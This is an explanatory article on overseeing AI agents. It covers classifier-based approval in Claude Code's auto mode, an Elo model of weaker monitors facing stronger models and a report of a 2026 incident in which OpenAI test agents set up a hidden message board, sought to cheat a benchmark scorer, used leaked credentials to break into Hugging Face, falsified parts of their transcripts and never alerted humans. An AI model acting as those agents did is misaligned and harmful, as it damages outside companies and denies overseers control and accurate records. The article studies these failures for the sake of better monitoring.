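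Even when a request is clear, the classifier can't foresee everything a command will do, because that can depend on files it hasn't read. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, measured this limit using other companies' models as both the agent and the classifier. Across 682 tasks, 14.8% had harmful results with auto mode, compared with 19.7% when commands ran without approval. They then replaced the classifier with a system that ran each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and showed the same approving model what had changed. This reduced harmful results to 10.0%.

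### Should one model guard another?

*Claude Code Auto Mode* (Pik, 2026) raised this objection in April, when Sonnet 4.6 was checking Opus 4.6. Pik co-founded Backslash Security, which sells companies controls for their coding agents. He thinks the classifier is almost certainly better than a tired human but inadequate alone. It may judge the same action differently on another try, and it can evaluate only what it receives. He wants fixed policies and activity logs to supplement it. Willison made a similar point in March and preferred a sandbox, which uses fixed rules to restrict an agent's access to files and networks.

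The results of Yang and colleagues support the complaint about consistency. Claude Code's classifier judged the same 24 out-of-bounds actions three times under the original requests and missed 13, then 10, then 16.

Sonnet and Opus come from the same company and probably share much of their training, so they may misread a request in the same way. The test by Yang and colleagues can't show whether this happens, because all three products paired an agent and a checker from the same supplier, and most of the errors involved unstated rules that a checker from any company would have had to guess.

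Anthropic's case depends on the two models receiving different information. The classifier doesn't read the agent's arguments or the web pages and files that might have misled the agent, so it can reach a different verdict even if the models are alike. This protects against planted text and persuasion by the agent, but not against both models misreading the user's request in the same way. Anthropic also argues that the classifier "doesn't need to be flawless to be valuable", because without it people approve nearly everything or turn the checks off.

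Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and doesn't offer auto mode as a replacement for careful review. For limits that must always hold, it points users to fixed rules that block a command in every mode. In August, Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day. But he noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection.

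## A mathematical model of weaker overseers and stronger systems

In auto mode, a developer can switch to a stronger agent while keeping the same model to check it. An error rate for one pair of models doesn't show how much protection the developer loses as the capability gap widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) built a mathematical model to estimate that loss in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treated oversight as a game between two AI models of unequal ability and predicted the winner from ratings like those used in chess. They also calculated whether a chain of models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one, would do better than a weak model overseeing a strong one directly.

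### Rating the two sides

The paper calls the model that does the monitoring the Guard and its opponent the Houdini. The Guard is typically the less capable of the two. They meet in four games:

- In Mafia, a party game, a group of Guards tries to work out which player is secretly the Houdini.
- In Debate, the Guard judges an argument between two Houdinis who defend opposite answers to a question.
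- In Backdoor Code, the Guard inspects a program for a deliberately planted flaw.
- In Wargames, a role-play, the Guard tries to keep a fictional company's AI contained, and a third model narrates and decides the outcome.

Engels and colleagues had up to 14 models play both roles in each game and recorded how often each Guard beat each Houdini. From these results they gave every model two Elo ratings per game, one as a Guard and one as a Houdini. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If the Guard's rating is D points below the Houdini's, the Guard wins with probability

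p = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

If the ratings are equal, the Guard has a 50% chance of winning. Its chance is 24% if it is rated 200 points lower than its opponent, and about 9% if it is rated 400 points lower. If the Guard has the higher rating, D is negative and its chance is above 50%.

### How oversight skill rises with general ability

A firm choosing a checker may know roughly how capable each model is in general, but probably not how well each would perform as a Guard. Engels and colleagues therefore compared the game ratings with a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

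The paper predicts a three-part relationship between a model's general ability and its rating in a game. Below a certain level of ability, the model can't play the game properly, and small improvements make no difference. Above that level, its rating in the game rises linearly with its general rating. Eventually it plays as well as the game allows, and further ability adds nothing. All three parts appeared in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy. For the four oversight games, the paper's estimates use only the rising part.

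The slope of that line can differ between the two roles. In Mafia, both sides improved with general ability, but Guards improved faster. In Debate and Wargames, Guards improved while Houdinis stayed roughly level. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis started well behind but improved faster than Guards, mainly because stronger models more often produced a flaw that worked. Guards were about as likely to catch a working flaw written by a strong model as one written by a weak model.

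A 400-point gap in general ability is therefore not always a 400-point gap in the game. The two gaps are equal if both ratings rise one point for each point of general ability and equally capable models are evenly matched in the game.

### Oversight in a chain

Suppose the billing firm's checker is 400 points weaker than its planner. The firm could add a reviewer halfway between them. The checker would oversee the reviewer, and once the firm had reason to trust the reviewer, the reviewer would oversee the planner. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Some proposals for controlling AI systems more capable than people rely on the same idea, with many more steps.

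Each step is easier than checking the planner directly because the gap is smaller. But every step must succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances for each step. If neither side has a built-in advantage, a single step across a gap of 400 succeeds 9.1% of the time. Two steps of 200 succeed 24% of the time each, so adding the reviewer lowers the overall chance to about 5.8% (0.24 × 0.24).

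Now suppose the task gives the Guard a 300-point advantage, so that it would beat an equally capable Houdini 85% of the time. In a single step, the Guard is effectively 400 − 300 = 100 points behind and wins 36% of the time. With two steps, each Guard faces an opponent 200 points stronger, so it is effectively 100 points ahead and wins 64% of the time. The chain then succeeds about 41% of the time.

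| Number of steps | No built-in advantage | Guard favoured by 300 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 36.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 41.0% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 37.8% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 33.3% |

These numbers follow from the paper's own definitions. It writes Δgeneral for the difference in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini, and Δdomain for the difference between their ratings in the game. If both slopes are one, the Guard's disadvantage at each of n steps is

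Δdomain − Δgeneral + Δgeneral/n.

Δgeneral is 400 in both columns of the table. Δdomain is 400 when the task favours neither side and 100 when it favours the Guard by 300. The paper also reports the surprising result that oversight gets easier as Δgeneral grows. This holds only if Δdomain stays fixed, which means that the Guard's built-in advantage grows along with Δgeneral.

With equal slopes, Engels and colleagues found that one step is best whenever the task is neutral or favours the Houdini. Extra steps help when the task favours the Guard by enough and the gap in general ability is large. For a gap of 400 points, the formula implies that two steps beat one when the Guard's advantage exceeds about 174 points. For gaps below about 240 points, two steps never beat one, however large the advantage. Even when the task very strongly favours the Guard, the best number of steps for a gap of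 400 is only about 2.3, because each extra step is another chance to fail.

The firm may not need the first step. If it already has good reason to trust the reviewer, for instance from its own tests, the reviewer can oversee the planner directly. With no built-in advantage, this raises the chance of success from 5.8% to 24%. A chain is useful only when the weakest model is the only one the firm can trust at the start.

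### The estimates for each game

Engels and colleagues then used the lines fitted to each game to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability, using the best number of steps for that game.

| Game | What happened as general ability rose | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides improved, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Guards improved, Houdinis stayed roughly level | 51.7% |
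| Backdoor Code | Both sides improved, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guards improved, Houdinis stayed roughly level | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is much higher than the rest, but a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time, while a random player would almost never win the other games. Success generally falls as the gap widens, and in a summary of the first version of the work, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the team put it close to zero at a gap of around 1,000.

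In the three games where Guards improved faster than Houdinis, the best number of steps rose with the gap, because later Guards in a chain are more capable and have a larger advantage. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best only for a middle range of gaps. At larger gaps, a single step was best again because Houdinis improved faster than Guards.

A gap of 400 points is also wider than any the researchers tested. Their models' Chatbot Arena ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a difference of 274 points. The estimates extend the fitted lines beyond the data and assume that neither side's skill levels off. They are also based on models available in early 2025, which are far weaker than those in use at the end of 2026.

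Even if the lines hold, a 10% success rate in Backdoor Code doesn't mean that a weak checker would catch 10% of a strong planner's mistakes. The researchers instructed the Houdinis to win, but a planner that has misread some code isn't trying to hide anything from the checker. The win rate also ignores false positives, so a Guard that flagged every program would never lose.

### Can one number describe ability?

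The Elo model can predict a match from general ratings only if general ability can be treated as a single number. This is a fair approximation for ordinary benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fitted one capability score to each model and found that it predicted benchmark results well, although some models did better in one field and worse in another than their score implied. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. In its three-factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. But with the best-fitting statistical methods, all three factors together predicted a model's score on an unseen benchmark somewhat better than the first factor alone.

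Oversight seems to fit a single scale less well. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, ran 14,000 games of a four-player version of Mafia with ten models. One player, the detective, knows who the mafioso is and has to convince a villager who knows nothing. The researchers gave each model three separate scores: m for deceiving as the mafioso, d for disclosing the truth as the detective, and v for telling the two apart as the villager. If p is the mafioso's chance of winning, their formula is

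log(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d).

The Elo formula depends only on the difference between two players' skills. Here, the villager's skill, v, multiplies the difference between the other two players' skills. If v is zero, the villager votes at random, however persuasive the detective is.

The rankings didn't follow general ability. Grok 3 Mini, a small and cheap model, was the best villager and voted correctly 85.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model at the time, voted correctly 50.6% of the time, about the same as guessing. Engels and colleagues had found that performance rose more steadily with general ability in their own version of Mafia, so the result may depend on the rules and on which models play. The result is still a reason to test how well a model checks others before relying on its general rating.

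Noticing a problem and acting on it can also take different abilities. In *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026), one model tried to sell another a used car with a hidden fault. A monitor with only 2 billion parameters read the seller's reasoning and warned the buyer when the seller was concealing something. The warnings made buyers more likely to walk away, but weaker buyers often still accepted a bad deal. In a mixed-model system, the monitor and the component that receives its warning may be different models, so the overseer has to consider the ability of both.

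Later theoretical work still uses the simpler assumption that a judge's accuracy rises with a single capability score, as in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026).

### Are the steps independent?

Multiplying the chances for each step assumes that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another, which could make errors add up or partly cancel out.

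Models in a mixed system often share weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes overlapped substantially more when the models were accurate, came from the same developer or had the same base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable.

Shared weaknesses can raise a chain's chance of success. In the two-step chain, each step succeeds 24% of the time. If the results are independent, both steps succeed 5.8% of the time. If the correlation between them is 0.3, because the same kinds of task are easy for both Guards, both succeed about 11% of the time, which is better than the 9% for a single step. The average chance at each step hasn't changed, but the successes now tend to occur together.

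Shared weaknesses do more harm when two monitors check the same work and the firm needs only one of them to notice a mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for this case. If the monitors miss a share p₁ and p₂ of the errors, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

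Suppose each monitor misses 10% of harmful edits. If their misses are independent, 1% of harmful edits get past both. With a correlation of 0.3, that rises to 3.7%, so the second monitor is much less useful than the firm might expect.

Gorbett and colleagues found that taking the second monitor from another company helped little. They used activation probes on 15 open-weight models to judge whether claims were true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's own error rate also mattered, and a model that differs more from the first isn't necessarily more accurate.

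Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. It was right 72.0% of the time, while its best member was right 71.8% of the time. With independent errors, the panel would have been right roughly 94% of the time.

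A monitor's usefulness also depends on how much its mistakes overlap with those of the component it watches. A checker trained similarly to the billing planner might read the same code and make the same mistake about the discount check. The Elo model predicts that a checker closer to the planner in ability will do better, and on the whole it probably will. But if capable models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other, the firm will gain less from upgrading the checker than the Elo model predicts.

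### What if the monitor sees only part of the exchange?

The Elo model has no term for how much the Guard can see, which differed between games. In Backdoor Code, the Guard received the problem description and the whole program. In some of the Debate tasks, the judge read the complete debate but not the article that the question was about. In Wargames, the narrator's updates to the Guard omitted anything the Guard wouldn't know. Each game set the same limits for every Guard, so a Guard's rating measures its skill with that particular view of the game and doesn't carry over to a system where the monitor sees less.

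The Elo formula assumes that a large enough advantage can bring the Guard's chance of winning arbitrarily close to 100%. A Guard rated 1,000 points above its opponent, for example, would win 99.7% of the time. Of the model's assumptions, this one fails most seriously in a mixed-model system, because even a very capable monitor can't find evidence that is missing from what it reads.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives an exact limit for a monitor that reads a single record. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of violations the monitor blocks and the share of harmless cases it allows. For any monitor,

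balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the records of harmless and harmful runs are. It is 0 if the two kinds of run produce the same records equally often, and 1 if no record could come from both. At a TV of 0, every monitor is reduced to guessing. At 0.2, the best possible monitor has a balanced accuracy of 60%.

Xu tested nine models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4, on whether an assistant had given a user another customer's data. When the record contained no clue, the models could only score at about chance, and all nine did. When every leak was visible because the value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address, a 20-line program scored 100% but the models averaged only 60.9%. More capable models were not detectably better, although a sample of nine could reveal only a large difference. Telling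 the models what to check raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. Yang and colleagues had found a similar effect in auto mode, where adding one sentence about what the agent could touch helped more than using a stronger checking model.

When the record alone wasn't enough, asking the models to imagine what the assistant would have answered if the other customer's data had been different left them at 50.4%. Rerunning the request with different data and giving the models a rule for comparing the two answers raised this to 90.0%.

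The same limit applies to the billing firm's checker when it reads only the worker's transcript, which may look the same whether or not the planner was right about the discount check. Neither a checker 400 points stronger nor a longer chain of models would help if it read only that transcript.

The firm could still use Elo ratings if it rated each combination of a model and what it can read. It could plant known mistakes in a copy of the billing program and run the checker twice, first with only the worker's transcript and then with the planner's messages and code as well. It would count false alarms separately. If the extra access raised the checker's success rate from 24% to 50%, it would be worth 200 Elo points, and the firm could compare that with the gain from a stronger checker and its cost.

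## The Hugging Face incident: two models, 1,200 agents and an unsanctioned message board

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing separately found a way to send one another messages. About 700 of them later took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI hadn't set the agents up as a team, but they shared findings, divided up work and gave one another assignments. The reasons for one agent's actions were often in another agent's transcript, so anyone reading a single transcript would often have missed them.

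The most detailed account of the agents' behavior is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It describes what they found in six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI chose the dates they examined and could remove confidential details. It didn't pay them, but it gave them free use of its models for the analysis. Their report and OpenAI's own technical report both came out on August 26.

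### Tasks that many agents couldn't solve

OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models can exploit security flaws in software. An agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve secret data, which serves as its answer. From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. It switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work to measure everything the models could do.

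Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The ExploitGym paper estimates that for 30 to 40% of the programs, the specified flaw cannot be used to reach the secret. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. Those tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

OpenAI also gave agents different budgets for how much reasoning they could do before their runs ended. Some agents had enough to run for days. Agents with larger budgets were more likely to end up on the message board.

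Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents through an official tool. During that training, some agents also found unofficial ways to communicate, and the training reinforced this behavior. OpenAI thinks this made the agents more likely to try something similar in July.

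### What happened from July 7 to July 13

The first agents in the investigators' records started on the evening of July 7. By late afternoon the next day, some were exchanging messages. At around 23:00 (all times are UTC), another agent, unaware of those messages, started what became the main message board. It had concluded that its task was impossible, and it used its first message to ask other agents for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

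Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. They could have submitted these answers and passed, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they had obtained them. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check this, so they spent the following days looking for a way around such a check.

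On the morning of July 9, a new agent joined the board with the same task as the founder and a much larger remaining budget. The founder gave its notes to the new agent, which began organising the search for a general way to cheat. At about the same time, the founder noticed that Hugging Face hosted a restricted dataset from a similar benchmark and asked whether any agent had a login.

On July 10, agent 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had left exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Early on July 11, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose private data. A second agent reproduced the result and posted it, and hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join in. At about 16:00, agent JAN183411 ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and it soon became one of the attack's main coordinators. Of the 533 agents that had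 been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

According to OpenAI, the agents eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why but suspect an outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

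The agents generally knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote in its chain of thought, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A few agents refused to take part.

### Who gave the assignments

The successor sent hundreds of assignments, which Wijk and colleagues estimate was about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on July 9 and had fallen to about 5% by July 11, when other coordinators were directing the attack on Hugging Face.

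The successor's influence reached further than those shares suggest, because the agents that received its assignments often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the successor. With so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. Even the lower figure would be about 200 of the 1,200 agents.

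On July 9, agent 49903 proposed an experiment to learn how the scorer worked. Several agents tried it, and then interest faded. The successor revived the project, put a series of other agents in charge of it, and told them to recruit agents whose budgets were nearly gone, because the experiment could ruin the volunteer's own task. On July 11, one recruit obtained part of the information with technical help from at least half a dozen others. The recruit's transcript might show who had recruited it, but an investigator would have to trace messages back through several other agents to learn that the successor had ordered the recruitment and that the idea was 49903's.

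However, assignments explain only some of what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues sorted the messages by type and counted about 3,800 in which agents explicitly coordinated work, for example by claiming a task or asking others to hold off. They also counted about 19,000 questions and requests, and about 37,000 messages sharing information or ideas. These categories are rough, since an agent could phrase an assignment as a request.

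The investigators had AI analysts examine the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. They found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, while only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labor. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, but the classifications fit what happened on July 11, when hundreds of agents changed course after one of them posted a successful result. The successor wasn't one of the attack's main coordinators. Stopping the agent that had given the most orders two days earlier would probably not have prevented the attack.

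Agents also approved and vetoed one another's plans. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one went ahead. In another case, an agent that had found access to an email account asked on the board whether to write to the owner of a restricted dataset. Agent 38148c, which had found the Hugging Face credentials, vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the agent that had asked dropped it. Sometimes asking was a formality. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and proceeded when no other agent replied.

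### Did stronger agents steer weaker ones?

The investigation covers budget in much more detail than ability. The founder handed over its work because the successor had more budget left. Long-running agents tended to take charge of projects and recruit others, while agents near the end of their runs did experiments that might destroy their own chances. The recruiters argued that such an agent had little to lose. There were exceptions, including one in which agents persuaded another to sacrifice its run even though it had a very large budget left.

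An agent could direct hundreds of others without being more capable than they were. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model, so most assignments must have passed between copies of that model. If agents of both kinds had given and received assignments in proportion to their numbers, about 90% of assignments (0.95 × 0.95) would have gone from one research-model agent to another.

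On a first reading, OpenAI's account suggests that the research model steered GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on the research model found the credentials and carried out the main steps of the break-in. The Sol agents mostly used what was already available. One reproduced an attack that others had developed, and another used a credential from the message board to read protected data.

But research-model agents outnumbered Sol agents by about 19 to 1, so they would have made most of the discoveries even if the two models had been equally capable. The investigators' AI analysts identified eleven agents as the main coordinators of the attack. If the coordinators had been chosen at random, there would have been a 57% chance (0.95^11) that all eleven ran on the research model. Finding no Sol agents among them would therefore be weak evidence that the models differed in ability.

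Differences in training could also account for the pattern. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and collaboration, which would help an agent become a coordinator whether or not it was better at cybersecurity. OpenAI calls the research model "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, but models of similar size can differ considerably in capability.

The Sol agents may also have been less willing to join the attack. A search for agents that had contact with the board returned 1,196 transcripts, 122 of them (about 10%) from Sol. Yet Sol accounted for only about 5% of the agents in the attack. If the two figures are comparable, a Sol agent that reached the board was about half as likely as a research-model agent to take part. That could reflect more caution, a smaller budget or less skill.

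Wijk and colleagues counted assignments by agent rather than by model, and they couldn't test the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. To separate ability from the other explanations, researchers would need to compare agents of both models on the same tasks and with the same budgets, then count how often research-model agents followed instructions from Sol agents and vice versa. Without that comparison, the incident is good evidence that agents can steer one another, but not that stronger agents steered weaker ones.

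### What single transcripts left out

The investigators learned how much a partial set of transcripts can leave out. On their first two visits, they had only about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These showed agents attacking Hugging Face and explaining why, but the investigators remained very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. They looked for the writers of 15 messages about the attack and found only three in their set. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and could trace a quarter of them.

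For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly all the transcripts of agents that had used the board, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators could then follow a project from one agent to the next. They also corrected some basic misunderstandings. For instance, they learned that "PHASEONE", which appeared often in the messages, was part of the names the founder and its successor had given themselves. They had assumed it referred to a stage of some project.

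That mistake also shows why the messages weren't enough on their own. Most were short strings of abbreviations, which agents working on similar tasks could apparently understand but people often couldn't. The writer's transcript could show what a message meant, and the reader's could show whether it had any effect.

Agent 53927's transcript, for example, ends just after the agent ran a risky test on its own environment. Read alone, the transcript suggests that the run failed because of one reckless command. The messages show that another agent had urged 53927 to volunteer and had warned it of the risk, and that others waited for its report. After about ten minutes without one, they concluded that 53927 would not come back and told everyone else not to repeat the test. A monitor that read only the transcript of the agent that urged 53927 to volunteer would have found no crash.

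Messages could also fill gaps in the transcripts. Technical resets had erased parts of some agents' records, along with the agents' memory of those periods. One agent found messages on the board that it didn't remember sending. Some agents also falsified small parts of their records, so the investigators couldn't assume every transcript was accurate.

Agents could also influence later agents without sending them messages. On July 19, agents running on a third OpenAI model, also unreleased, found material that earlier agents had left in an internal system and used it to regain administrator access to that system. A monitor could see the discovery in their transcripts but would need the earlier agents' records to learn how the material got there.

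### How the investigators linked messages to writers and readers

Wijk and colleagues started with a copy of the message board that contained about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. After grouping the fragments, they had about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages.

The name on a message didn't prove who had written it. On July 13, one agent reported that it had accidentally posted under another's name, and at least 19 agents then began to sign messages cryptographically. The investigators therefore tried to trace each message to the action in a transcript that had posted it. As a test, they drew 100 messages at random and had an AI analyst search all the transcripts for their origin. It found the exact action for 93 of them and the likely writer for another six. The investigators concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity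 on the board. The transcripts contained only a little over 90% of the activity, because parts of many transcripts were missing.

To tell which agents had influenced others, the investigators also needed to know the order of events. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. Agents sometimes saw the current time, for example in the output of a command, and the investigators used these moments to estimate the times in between. They checked the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from the others. The median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. Errors were largest near the start or end of a run and in stretches where the agent had rarely seen the time.

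Finally, the investigators looked for the messages that had mattered. For each portion of a transcript, a model picked the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read. The model counted a message as read only if the agent had done something substantial with it. It also rated, from 1 to 5, how much each message had changed what the reader did. By matching the two lists, the investigators could connect a writer to its readers and see what happened next.

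This is better evidence of influence than a count of messages, since an agent can send hundreds of orders that others ignore. But the ratings are a model's judgment, and an agent that changed course after reading a message might have done so anyway. The matching was also imperfect, producing about 110,000 messages, more than the board held, partly because it included some failed attempts to post. AI analysts did most of this work, and the investigators could check only part of it.

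An ordinary mixed-model system needn't require so much reconstruction. When the billing firm's scaffold logs an instruction from the planner, it can also number the instruction and attach that number to any work the worker passes on. A simple search would then trace an action back to the planner. OpenAI had no such record because the agents were communicating through a channel it hadn't meant them to have.

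### Why OpenAI's monitoring didn't catch the attack

OpenAI already used AI models to monitor its agents' chains of thought in many of its largest training runs and in most of its internal coding agents. It had concentrated this monitoring on coding agents rather than research work. The monitors weren't running on the ExploitGym tests, where the agents wrote openly about cheating and about attacking another company.

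OpenAI's network security tools had raised alarms before the attack. Agents had been using an earlier message board since May, and late that month an internal team noticed some of that activity, along with unauthorised internet access. On June 27, a security tool detected suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

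The agents' heavy use of that service made it fail on July 4. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the weakness it had found and rebuilt the service, which erased the message board. It restarted the tests on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the board or understand the significance of agents communicating with one another. They treated the episode as a security flaw in one piece of software, so the agents had the same reasons to look for a new channel when the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

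Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, a security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network. The resulting investigation connected the agents to Hugging Face on July 20, nine days after they first got into its systems.

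The agents didn't report one another. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. Some considered it outside their task, and others saw no obvious way to reach anyone. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead, where only other agents could read them.

### How an improved monitor would have done

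After the incident, OpenAI tested its monitors on records of the agents' activity. It concluded that the system it had in use by late August would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The breach began at about 04:40 on July 11, so the page would have gone out by early on July 10. The security team would then have had several hours to stop the tests before agent 38148c posted the credentials.

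This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about how the system would handle a different sort of incident. In its reviews of past runs, OpenAI had used its findings from this incident to make its monitors better at recognising the same kinds of behavior.

OpenAI also gave no false-positive rate. With tens of thousands of agents running, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs would have produced hundreds of false alarms. Outsiders have little evidence to check the claim against. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards from their investigation, and the LessWrong commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticises the technical report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning. OpenAI's shorter account quotes some of it, but not enough for anyone to repeat the test.

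OpenAI also tried its auto-review system, which works much like Claude Code's auto mode. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. Customers could already use the system in OpenAI's coding product, but OpenAI hadn't applied it to the ExploitGym agents.

Both results are plausible because so much of the misconduct was visible in individual agents' reasoning and actions. A monitor could see that an agent was attacking a company unrelated to its task without reconstructing the whole message network. The messages would have mattered more for the response, because responders would have needed the message board to see how many agents were involved and which runs to stop. With only a single alarming transcript, they might have stopped one agent and left hundreds of others working on the same plan.

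OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitor detects something concerning. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under a rule like that, the responders who found the first message board in June would have had to justify letting the test continue.

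## Using AI reviewers to read other models' records

Wijk and colleagues had six days to analyze about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 50 hours to read a transcript of one million tokens (roughly 750,000 words), and more than 30 years of full-time work to read 1,300 of that length. They therefore relied on AI reviewers, which are monitors that read records after the event. They are unusually frank about what went wrong. Other researchers have tested similar reviewers on transcripts where the right answer was known.

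### How the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol

The reviewers were agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They often managed large trees of sub-agents, which searched the transcripts and messages for patterns and selected a few excerpts for the investigators to read themselves. The work used roughly $400,000 in credits, or about $300 per transcript. OpenAI raised the limit on how much text the agents could process from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. Its safeguards against cybersecurity misuse interfered with the analysis at first, so OpenAI gave the investigators access to Sol without those safeguards.

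The investigators couldn't question the research model behind most of the attack, so they had to learn about its motives mainly from the transcripts, and largely from Sol's reading of them.

The AI reviewers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues found these reports hard to follow, and the most important findings often didn't stand out. Spot checks were slow because excerpts made little sense out of context. The investigators had to trust much of the analysis without checking it.

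### What the reviewers got wrong

Some mistakes were factual errors. One reviewer missed a large amount of data while preparing an early figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported several made-up differences between two sets of transcripts.

Counts were also unreliable. One search found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in falsifying their own transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria found around 50%. Another search found 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified tool results, but it missed several cases, including one involving the founder of the message board. The investigators expect the true numbers to be higher than 20% and 96.

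The reviewers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, and had given the change an innocuous description. The reviewer that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second reviewer look at the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. It argued that the agent had approval from the message board and might have believed that the repository's owner approved too. But the board consisted of other agents, which had no authority over Hugging Face's code.

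Both reviewers misjudged what they read, but neither seems to have lied, and Wijk and colleagues found no specific evidence that either had played down the deception on purpose. Anthropic keeps an agent's own text away from auto mode's classifier because the text might persuade the classifier. Investigators who want to know why an agent acted need that text, but they could give a second reviewer only the actions and compare the two reviewers' accounts.

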